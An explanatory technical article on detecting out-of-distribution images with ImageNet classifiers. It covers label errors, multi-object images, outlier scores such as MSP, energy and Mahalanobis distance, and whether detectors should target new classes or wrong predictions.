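# Telling genuinely anomalous images from in-distribution images that confuse a classifier, tested on ImageNet

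## What a flagged image can turn out to be

An image classifier assigns every photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs will label an airplane as a cat or a dog. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch such inputs. A detector attached to the classifier computes a score for each image and flags those that score too low. People use the flags to find new classes and collect data on them, or to stop a wrong prediction before anyone acts on it.

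Many flagged images show something from a class the classifier was trained to recognize. The object may be drawn or shown in extreme close-up, it may appear beside several objects from other classes in the training set, or the image's label may be wrong. Researchers have studied how to tell these images from genuinely unfamiliar ones largely on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that serves as the standard example of familiar data.

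### What the classifier outputs

A modern image classifier is a neural network, and its last two stages matter most here. The network first turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, the features, which are its internal representation of the image. (DINOv2, one large network in current use, produces 1,536 of them.) A final layer then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

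pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum is over all classes. The classifier predicts the class with the highest p.

The top softmax probability, p, can be a poor estimate of the chance that the prediction is right. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives the top class 0.87. Raising its logit to 7 increases that to 0.98, because the exponential grows quickly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class still got an average probability of 91%. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for "something else".

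### How ImageNet-1k got its labels

ImageNet's makers took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they typed the name of each class into several image search engines, added words from the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) puts the accuracy of the search engines at about 10%, so most of the images they returned were wrong.

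Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, therefore had to check the candidate images. They saw the definition of one class and a set of candidates, and picked out the images that contained an object of that class. Several workers voted on each image, and classes that are hard to recognise needed more agreement. For example, an image might need five votes to be labelled a Burmese cat, but fewer to be labelled a cat. This produced about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class), each with exactly one label.

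Russakovsky and colleagues then checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images, a project they call ReImageNet, and estimated a much higher error rate of about 12%.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the trouble with ImageNet's labels to the question that workers had to answer. Workers could only accept or reject the label already set by the search query, and they did not know the other 999 classes. A worker shown a terrier labeled as a similar breed will probably accept the label, since ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds and few people can tell them all apart. The instructions also told workers to ignore any other objects in the picture, even those that belonged to ImageNet classes.

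### Familiar and unfamiliar images

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it contains an object of at least one known class, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it contains none. This definition depends only on the image's content. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines OOD detection as finding images from any distribution other than the training one. By that definition, a cartoon of a cat can be OOD for a classifier that learned cats from photographs.

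The cartoon is an example of covariate shift, a change in how images look while the classes stay the same. Semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier never learned, such as the airplane. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines both formally. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images x differs between training and test, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but the correct label y for a given image stays the same, P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). Under semantic shift, the training and test sets share no classes. In practice, the border between the two shifts depends on where each class ends, which people dispute.

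### From a score to a flag

A detector consists of a threshold τ and a function s that maps an image x to a single number, the outlier score. It accepts the image as in-distribution if s(x) ≥ τ and flags it otherwise. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the p of the predicted class. Feature-based scores instead measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, models the training features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud and takes the distance to the nearest cloud, adjusted for the clouds' shape. Distances get a minus sign so that, as with MSP, a high score means the image is familiar.

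Ten invented images can illustrate the two measures of quality that recur throughout the literature. Six are ID, with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.40, and four are OOD, with scores of 0.88, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID images. Lower is better. Accepting five of the six ID images would reach only 83%, so the threshold must accept all six, which puts it at 0.40. Two of the four OOD images (0.88 and 0.55) also score above 0.40, so FPR@95 is 50%.

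AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The ID image scores higher in 20 of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for chance.

Removing the one odd in-distribution image, which scores 0.40, would raise the threshold to 0.72, lower FPR@95 to 25% and raise AUROC to 90%. So a few strange-looking in-distribution images can make a detector look much worse, especially on FPR@95.

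Neither measure gives the share of flagged images that are really OOD, because that share also depends on how many of the images tested are OOD. However good the detector is, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images flags the other 5%, which is about 2,500 images on the ImageNet validation set.

### Five kinds of flagged image

Some flagged images show an object of no known class, which is what a detector of new classes is meant to find. The ImageNet validation set contains a photograph of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched for such images among those that the ReImageNet annotators could not place in any class. Some of the images they found show close relatives of a known class, such as a tayra labeled "weasel" or a concert tuba labeled "French horn". Others resemble the class only in texture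 or shape, such as a cloud-filled sky labeled "wool" or a hexagonal pattern labeled "honeycomb". They call an image OOD only if no object of any ImageNet class is visible anywhere in it, including the background.

Other flagged images show a known class in an unusual way. One validation image labelled "cucumber" shows a cucumber made of wool. Volkov and colleagues count toys, drawings and sculptures as members of the class they depict, and mark them as "renditions". This is a convention, and someone who didn't count a woollen cucumber as a cucumber would sort the image differently. All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested were less accurate on renditions than on single-label images overall, by between 1.3 and 9.8 percentage points. What counts as unusual also depends on the class. Every image of a triceratops, for example, is a rendition, because there are no photographs of live ones.

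Unusual framing can have a similar effect on a detector without changing the classifier's prediction. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, the prediction stayed the same, but the image's score fell in rank against a test set of unfamiliar images, by 38% under the ViM detector and 40% under ReAct.

A flagged image can also contain several known classes. In one ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse", the ReImageNet annotators also marked a keyboard, its space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade. All eight are ImageNet classes, so a classifier has to divide a total probability of one among eight defensible answers. Sometimes a single object fits two classes, as a woollen cardigan fits both "cardigan" and "wool". Volkov and colleagues found more than one class in 33.3% of the validation images, compared with between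 11% and 22% in earlier relabellings. They attribute the difference to having set out to label every visible object.

A fourth possibility is that the object belongs to a known class but the image is labelled as a different one. A validation image labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, and ImageNet has a class for each. The two snakes evolved to look so alike that non-experts can hardly tell them apart. The annotators identified the snake through a reverse image search, which led to a wildlife biologist in Utah, far from the Sahara. Some errors are more obvious, such as an image labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

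Finally, nobody can label some images with certainty. Two photographs in ReImageNet show a white, creamy substance on somebody's skin. In one, a festival-like background and stripes on the face suggest body paint; in the other, a beach and a sun hat suggest sunscreen. Either substance could be in either photograph, and Volkov and colleagues say they can only guess from the context. "Sunscreen" is an ImageNet class and body paint is not, so the guess may decide whether the festival picture is ID. The beach picture is ID either way, because the woman in it wears a bikini, which is also an ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues have a separate verdict, "ambiguous", for objects that cannot be identified from the available evidence and for images too damaged to judge.

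The kinds overlap. The woollen cucumber is a strange cucumber and an image with two valid labels. The supposed pier has a wrong label and shows two known classes. The most important overlap is between unknown objects and wrong labels. An OOD image in ImageNet always has a wrong label, because its label must be one of the 1,000 classes and it shows none of them. The barb and the sidewinder are both label errors, so a search for wrong labels will find both but won't show which one is OOD.

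An ID image can also be misclassified because of an object that belongs to no ImageNet class. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine et al., 2022) reviews the mistakes of a large classifier, including a photograph of a chinchilla that it called a hamster. Chinchillas are not an ImageNet class, but the photograph is labeled "syringe", so it is ID as long as a syringe is visible.

### Three questions

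Much of the confusion about flagged images comes from treating three questions as one: whether the image shows a known class, whether the classifier will be wrong about it, and whether its label is right. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Image | Known class present? | Classifier wrong? | Label right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denison barb, labelled "electric ray" | No | Always | No |
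| Ostrich, zoomed in | Yes | Not because of the zoom | Yes |
| Computer mouse among seven other known objects | Yes | Depends which answers count | Yes, but incomplete |
| Sidewinder, labelled "Saharan horned viper" | Yes | "Sidewinder" is correct but counts as an error | No |
| White stripes on a face at a festival | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish whether an image falls outside the known classes from whether the classifier gets it wrong. They imagine a classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears and is shown a kind of ape missing from its training images. People can disagree about whether the image is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier answered "ape". The result depends on the classifier, and a better one may get the same image right. A meerkat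 or a house number is an outlier, and any prediction for it is wrong, so the two questions have the same answer.

The question about the label arises only inside a dataset, since a photograph that arrives in use has no label. It still affects the question about errors, because researchers usually decide whether a classifier was wrong by comparing its prediction with the label. ImageNet labels a picture of a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, as "bee", so a classifier that answered "fly" was marked wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by one model and judged that in 298 of them the prediction was correct, the case was unclear or the label was at fault. Incomplete labels can also cause correct answers to be counted as errors. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on images with several objects, and that the gap almost disappeared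 when they accepted the name of any object in the picture.

Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose method is the field's standard baseline, described detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar images as distinct problems but used one score, the maximum softmax probability, for both. It worked fairly well on each. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the score separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from unrelated photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. But wrong predictions and unfamiliar images both tend to get low scores, so a user can't tell from a low score alone which of the two they are looking at.

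## Why outlier scores flag ordinary images

Each outlier score measures something that usually accompanies a known object, such as a confident prediction or features close to those of the training images, rather than the object's presence itself. The detector therefore flags some ordinary images that lack this sign and passes some unfamiliar images that have it. Which images it misclassifies depends on the score's formula.

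### Scores computed from the logits

Three common scores use only the logits, written z₁ to z_K for K classes, with z_max for the largest.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | exp(z_max) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | The top class's share of the total |
| Maximum logit | z_max | Evidence for the top class alone |
| Energy | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | Combined evidence for all the classes |

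Papers usually define energy with a minus sign, so low values mean familiar images. Without the minus sign, high values mean familiar images, as with the other scores.

MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged but raises the maximum logit and the energy by 5, so those two scores reflect the overall strength of the evidence, while MSP does not. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) adopts Dietterich and Guyer's view that logits measure familiarity and that an unfamiliar object gets a small logit for every class.

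An invented example with 1,000 classes makes the difference concrete. Every logit is 0 unless the table gives a value.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two known objects | 12 and 12 | 0.50 | 12 | 12.7 |
| Unfamiliar object | 7 | 0.52 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Unfamiliar close relative of a known class | 12 | 0.99 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Known object in an unusual form | 7 | 0.52 | 7 | 7.6 |

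For the picture with two known objects, the softmax sum has two terms of exp(12), about 162,755 each, and 998 terms of 1. The top class therefore gets a probability of 0.50, and the energy, which is the logarithm of the sum, is 12.7. For the unfamiliar object, the sum has one term of exp(7), about 1,097, and 999 terms of 1, so the top class gets 0.52 and the energy is 7.6. The ordinary picture is thus slightly more anomalous than the unfamiliar object by MSP, but much more familiar by energy. The unfamiliar object's energy is only slightly above 6.9 (the logarithm of 1,000), which is the energy of an image whose logits are all 0.

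Energy doesn't help with the close relative. A tayra that gets a logit of 12 for "weasel" has the same scores as a clear photograph of a weasel with that logit, so it passes under both MSP and energy. No other formula based on the logits alone could separate the two pictures. The last row has the opposite problem. A woollen cucumber that reaches only 7 for "cucumber" gets the same scores as the unfamiliar object, so any threshold that flags one also flags the other.

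Energy's advantage on pictures with several objects also depends on the logits for those objects staying high, and ordinary training works against that. The standard loss for an image with label y is −log p_y. Its slope with respect to the logit of any other class k is p_k, so training lowers the logits of all other classes, especially the most probable ones. If a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a training step on it lowers the keyboard logit. The loss also stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount, so it doesn't directly set the overall level that energy measures. Unfamiliar images often get lower logits, but nothing in the loss requires this.

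### Logit scores on real ImageNet images

Li and colleagues tested real images with several correct labels. They took the number of correct labels for each ImageNet validation image from ReaL, a human relabelling published in 2020. Their unfamiliar images came from the ImageNet-OOD test set. Yang and colleagues built that set from ImageNet-21K, ImageNet's much larger parent collection, using classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's 1,000. Li and colleagues ran two ResNets (a long-established design), two vision transformers, or ViTs (a newer design), and the largest DINOv2 model.

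The multi-label images had clearly higher average uncertainty than other ImageNet images under various logit scores. The AUROC for telling them from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 0.6, so in roughly four out of ten random pairs, the ImageNet-OOD image got a lower uncertainty score than the multi-label one. Energy does not prevent this confusion in practice as it does in the invented example.

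Part of the difficulty comes from ImageNet-OOD itself, which these scores separate poorly even from ordinary ImageNet images in general. With a ResNet-50, the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepts 77% of ImageNet-OOD under MSP and 80% under the maximum logit. With the largest DINOv2 model, it accepts 56% under MSP and 45% under the maximum logit, so the better score depends on the network. Li and colleagues found that this error rate, called FPR@95, averaged 66.5% for MSP across 14 models and three unfamiliar test sets.

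They argue that logit scores measure label uncertainty, meaning doubt about which known class is correct, but detecting new classes requires estimating whether any known class is correct. Unfamiliar images often have high label uncertainty, but so does an image of a desk covered in known objects. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar images. On the "striped" class of Textures, a collection of surface patterns, the logit scores did about as well as chance because the networks were as confident about stripes as about ImageNet photographs. A small network that Li and colleagues trained on only cars and trucks was very confident that pictures of dogs showed trucks.

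### Why misclassified images get flagged

False alarms also cluster on images the classifier gets wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) split the CIFAR-10 test images by whether their network classified them correctly. They then measured how well four detectors separated each group from unfamiliar images, averaging over four outside datasets.

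Every detector did much worse at separating unfamiliar images from misclassified images than from correctly classified ones. FPR@95 ranged from 11% to 37% against correctly classified images and from 39% to 85% against misclassified ones. A threshold that kept 95% of the misclassified images would therefore also let through at least 39% of the unfamiliar images. LeVine and colleagues report that all the detectors they tested failed mainly on misclassified images.

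This is expected for MSP, since many errors occur where two classes have similar probabilities. LeVine and colleagues' own detector depends on errors more directly. It divides the logits by a temperature, a number the network learns to set for each image so that confidence is high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong. Misclassified training images thus stand in for unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits as the familiar data and Textures as the unfamiliar data, the detector had an AUROC of 95.5% when the network's training accuracy was 88%. Five epochs (passes through the training data) later, accuracy had reached 98%, which left the detector few errors to learn from, so its AUROC fell to 7.9%, far below chance.

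Noisy training labels make the overlap worse. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested networks trained on data with many wrong labels. In one comparison, they measured how well the energy score separated misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC fell from about 71% with clean training labels to about 50%, which is chance, with noisy labels, even though the network trained on noisy labels made fewer errors. Across their settings, 93% of misclassified images had low-confidence predictions.

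These experiments used small images and often deliberately corrupted the labels, in some cases 80% or 90% of them, so they don't show how large the effect is on ImageNet. The mechanism should still apply there. The wrong label on the sidewinder test image cannot lower its score, because the score is computed without the label, but wrong labels in the training set can. If the training pictures labeled "sidewinder" and those labeled "Saharan horned viper" each include both snakes, a classifier that fits them will learn to divide its probability between the two classes, and MSP will give low scores to good photographs of either snake.

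On ImageNet, some of the flagged "errors" will also be correct predictions with bad labels, like those in Vasudevan and colleagues' review.

### Scores computed from the features

Feature-based scores avoid the division of probability among classes. They have their own ways of making ordinary images look strange.

To compute the Mahalanobis distance, one first runs all the training images through the network and records their features φ(x). The average for class c is its mean, μ_c. One then measures how the features spread around their class means and summarises that in a single matrix Σ, the covariance, which all classes share. The score of a new image is

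s(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

that is, minus the distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse of Σ rescales each direction by how much the training images vary along it. Suppose the features consist of two unrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the mean along the first has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, and an image 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. A modest deviation in a direction that rarely varies can make an image look very unfamiliar, whether or not that direction has anything to do with which object is in the picture.

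Sharing one covariance among 1,000 classes causes further false alarms. If a class is more varied than average, many of its images will lie far from its mean by the shared measure. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found signs of this in SwinV2-B, a widely used vision transformer. When the detector accepted 95% of ImageNet test images, the 5% it flagged came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. With 50 images per class, flagging 5% at random would include images from about 920 classes.

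Müller and Hein trace much of the problem to the length of the feature vector, √(Σᵢ φᵢ²), which varied far more between and within classes than Gaussian distributions would allow. The detector gave higher outlier scores to images with longer feature vectors, regardless of what the images showed. Plain black or single-colour images tend to have short vectors, so the detector accepted some of them as ImageNet photographs.

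The remedy is to first divide each feature vector by its length. With SwinV2-B, this cut FPR@95 from 58% to 31% on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images whose makers excluded known objects. The flagged ImageNet images then came from 728 classes, a more even spread than before but still fewer classes than chance would give.

The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that classes form clouds of any particular shape. It keeps the features of the training images, scales them to length one, and measures how far a new image is from its k-th closest training image:

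s(x) = −‖φ̂(x) − φ̂(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Here φ̂ is the scaled feature vector and x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training image. A class can have two quite different appearances, such as whole and sliced cucumbers, without causing difficulty if the training set has plenty of each, but a rare appearance is a problem. If k is 50 and the training set contains ten woollen cucumbers, the fiftieth neighbour of a new woollen cucumber must be something else, which may be far away even if the photograph is clear.

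Müller and Hein compared these scores on 44 ImageNet models and five unfamiliar test sets. Average FPR@95 was 53% for both MSP and energy, 49% for the maximum logit and the nearest-neighbour distance, 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance, and 35% for its version with scaled features. Most of the test sets contain some known objects, so the absolute figures make every detector look somewhat worse than it is.

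*Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy experiment to show why no single score catches every outlier. The researchers trained a classifier on points in the plane that formed two half-moons, one for each class, and added three clusters of outliers. The softmax score missed the first cluster, which was far from all the training data, because it was also far from the boundary between the classes. The softmax score did well on the second cluster, which lay on that boundary, but distance scores failed because the points were close to both classes. The third cluster was far from each half-moon but inside the region the two spanned together, so a single distribution fitted to all the data missed it.

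In the half-moon data, every test point in the cluster on the boundary is an outlier by construction, but in ImageNet the space between two classes also contains ordinary images. An image of a woollen cardigan belongs between "cardigan" and "wool", so a score that is good at detecting unfamiliar objects in that region will also tend to flag woollen cardigans.

### What the features leave out

A better distance formula can still only use the information in the features. A classifier learns features that separate its known classes, and its training doesn't require features that distinguish those classes from everything else. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the dogs almost entirely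 overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance.

To estimate how much of the error comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, then tested it on new examples from the same two sources. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so the oracle's score serves as a ceiling, and they treat the remaining error, 1 − AUROC, as error that no feature-based method can remove. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups.

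The Mahalanobis distance fell well short of the oracle, mostly because the features included irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 strongest directions, whichever gave the best result, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

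Which directions are useful depends on the unfamiliar images. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection significantly worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. Selecting the directions therefore requires knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

Lee and Kang (2026) measured this failure to transfer in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They fitted a linear detector to the features of 11 ImageNet networks in two ways. In the first, they trained the detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half. In the second, they trained it on several unfamiliar datasets and tested it on one left out of training.

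| Detector | ImageNet AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear fit, tested on the same unfamiliar dataset | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Linear fit, tested on a new unfamiliar dataset | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| Distance-based score with nothing fitted to unfamiliar images | 89.1% | 80.8% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting the detector disappeared when it was tested on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, fitting made the detector worse. The detectors had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no harm, so modest tuning seems safe.

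Li and colleagues' oracle is linear, so its errors show a limit only for linear methods, and a more flexible one might do better. But Lee and Kang gained only 0.2 points on ImageNet when they used a small neural network in place of the linear fit, which suggests that the restriction makes little difference. The oracle also learns from the same unfamiliar dataset used to test it. It can exploit quirks of that dataset, so its score may be higher than any detector of unfamiliar classes in general could reach.

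### Models of how probable an image is

Another approach ignores the classes and models the distribution of the training images directly. The model assigns each image x a density p(x), and a detector flags images whose density is low. Li and colleagues argue that this method, too, doesn't directly measure whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD). By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD rises with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the model supplies only the denominator.

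In their example, familiar data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density model that fits the familiar data best is the curve centred on 0. It gives −2 and 2 the same low density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is probably not. Ranking points by this model gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model centred very far to the left would fit the familiar data badly, but it would rank points further right as more unfamiliar, which raises AUROC to about 92%, the best possible. This works only because the unfamiliar data are on the right. If they were centred on −2, the same model would usually rank unfamiliar points as more familiar than familiar ones.

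Density can also make images look anomalous just because they belong to small categories. Imagine a dataset that is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common dog breeds and ten equally common cat breeds. A model that tracks individual breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 1 in 2,000 and each cat breed 1 in 20, so it rates every dog as 100 times less likely than every cat. If the aim is to find animals other than dogs and cats, the model should treat all dogs as one group, but the data doesn't specify that grouping.

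Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model that fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the model fit ImageNet progressively worse, but its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, offers a reason: dividing by the covariance shrinks the directions in which features vary most, and the information that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones may lie in those directions.

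Models that work on whole images did no better. A diffusion model (a kind of image generator) trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist pictures fairly well but failed badly on Textures. It could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on any, so its score did not mark them as unusual.

One proposed fix is to ask whether an image is typical instead of whether its density is high. In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, the centre has the highest density, but almost every sample lies at a distance of about √d from it, where d is the number of dimensions. A point exactly at the centre is therefore highly unusual when judged by distance, but typical when judged by the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. Li and colleagues conclude that one still has to choose which property to measure, and that the right choice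 depends on what one wants to call unfamiliar.

### Do large pretrained models answer the objection?

Li and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar data with classifiers trained only on familiar data is "fundamentally flawed" and has no easy fix. They define OOD more broadly than the absence of a known object, but their main experiments use new classes, so the objection applies under either definition.

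The best evidence against such a sweeping verdict comes from large models pretrained on other data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and tested how well it could separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. This is hard because the two sets contain similar things. The Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 96%, up from a previous best of 85%, and plain MSP reached 92%. The researchers also scored about 96% when they tried the task themselves, though this was only a rough estimate of human performance.

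Müller and Hein found a similar gain on ImageNet. With their scaled Mahalanobis distance, the large network ConvNeXtV2-L had an FPR@95 of 43% on NINCO when trained only on ImageNet-1k. The version pretrained on ImageNet-21K had 18.4%, the lowest of all 44 models, although its classification accuracy was only about two points higher.

Part of this success may come from features the networks learned in pretraining, since ImageNet-21K contains thousands of classes beyond the standard 1,000, including objects that count as unfamiliar in the test. Li and colleagues note that every ImageNet-OOD picture comes from ImageNet-21K, and that networks pretrained there have a much higher AUROC on that test set with almost no change in accuracy. Labels explain only part of the benefit. Fort and colleagues found that a transformer pretrained on the ImageNet-21K pictures without their labels still reached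 89% on the CIFAR task, against 93% for one pretrained with labels and stopped at a similar accuracy.

People sorting images can reasonably use a network pretrained on broader data. The gain is likely to be smaller on objects that were rare or absent in pretraining, and a benchmark made of common objects will not measure that difference.

Scale alone has not removed the problem. Li and colleagues tested twelve models up to the largest DINOv2. Even with that model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%, and the best of six ordinary detectors performed much worse than the oracle. Choosing a more accurate classifier does not reliably help either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ImageNet models and found that detection tends to improve as accuracy rises to a reasonable level, but that more elaborate training methods can raise accuracy further while making detection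 worse. The particular pairing of model and detector accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance.

Balachandran's paper replies most directly to Li and colleagues. It began with a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The network had trained on memos, the class that the test counted as unfamiliar, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from training, the score rose to 0.911. Some apparent detection failures are therefore mistakes in the test. But correcting this mistake did not close the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 settings without the error, a classifier trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar examples separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

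Researchers also disagree about why detectors miss unfamiliar images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, attributes confident predictions on these images mostly to approximation errors and other mistakes in the methods, which leaves room for better methods. It agrees that the problem is far from solved and that difficult or mislabelled familiar images naturally receive high uncertainty. Müller and Hein's work gives some support to the view that the methods are at fault, since one extra division lowered the Mahalanobis distance's average FPR@95 by 7.6 points. But no such correction would help with the network that had learned nothing to separate dogs from cats.

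Outlier scores come with no guarantee of accuracy, because each measures something other than the presence of a known object. With broad pretraining, though, their errors can be fairly small. Better models can also reduce false alarms, but only if the user lowers the threshold. Accepting 99% of familiar images instead of 95% would cut the number flagged in the ImageNet validation set from about 2,500 to about 500, but it would also let more unfamiliar images through.

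## Deciding whether to detect new classes or wrong predictions

Suppose a classifier calls the woollen cucumber a sock, and a detector flags the image. The flag is a false alarm in new-class detection, where the detector should flag only images that show no known class, but it is correct in failure detection, where the detector should flag every image that the classifier gets wrong.

| Image shows | Prediction | New-class detection | Failure detection |
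| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A known class | Right | Accept | Accept |
| A known class | Wrong | Accept | Flag |
| No known class | Always wrong | Flag | Flag |

The two targets differ only on misclassified images of known classes, but this group is large on ImageNet. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that a ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the 50,000 validation images wrong according to their original labels.

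### The case for detecting wrong predictions

Jaeger and colleagues point out that most papers on OOD detection have the stated goal of stopping classifiers from failing silently, but instead test whether a score can separate one dataset from another. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting a familiar-looking image even when the classifier is wrong about it.

They recommend measuring failures directly with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is computed by accepting the highest-scoring image, then the top two, and so on until all are accepted, and averaging the error rates of these accepted sets. A lower AURC is better. If a classifier gets one of ten images wrong, the AURC is 0.01 when the score ranks that image last and 0.29 when it ranks it first.

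Jaeger and colleagues used this measure to compare methods from four research fields on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and biomedical images. No published method beat the plain softmax score across the whole range of failures. For example, with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the average error rate among accepted images was 7.0% for the softmax score and 15.8% for the Mahalanobis distance when the test included subclasses missing from training. When the test included unrelated pictures from Tiny ImageNet instead, the rates were 25.5% for the softmax score and 22.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. Scores designed for OOD detection tended to do best only on new classes very different from the known ones.

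The study also found that standard 32-bit arithmetic can make MSP perform worse, because very confident predictions all round to a probability of exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. On a test made of ImageNet images, a vision transformer's AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 88.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.4% with 64-bit. Anyone using MSP as a baseline should therefore compute it in 64-bit precision.

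Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of a classifier's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect detector by using the true ID and OOD labels in place of a score. In 18 tests with new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were all on images of known classes.

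That percentage depends on how common new classes are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images show new classes and the classifier gets 20% of the other 9,900 wrong. It then makes 2,080 errors, and a perfect new-class detector stops only 100 of them, or about 5%.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make the same argument for covariate shift, using ImageNet classifiers. They tested two networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 36% of the images right, and a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with captions, got 61%. Rejecting every rendition would discard the 61% that CLIP gets right, while accepting every one would let through the 64% that the ordinary network gets wrong. Averly and Chao conclude that a detector should reject the images its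 own classifier gets wrong.

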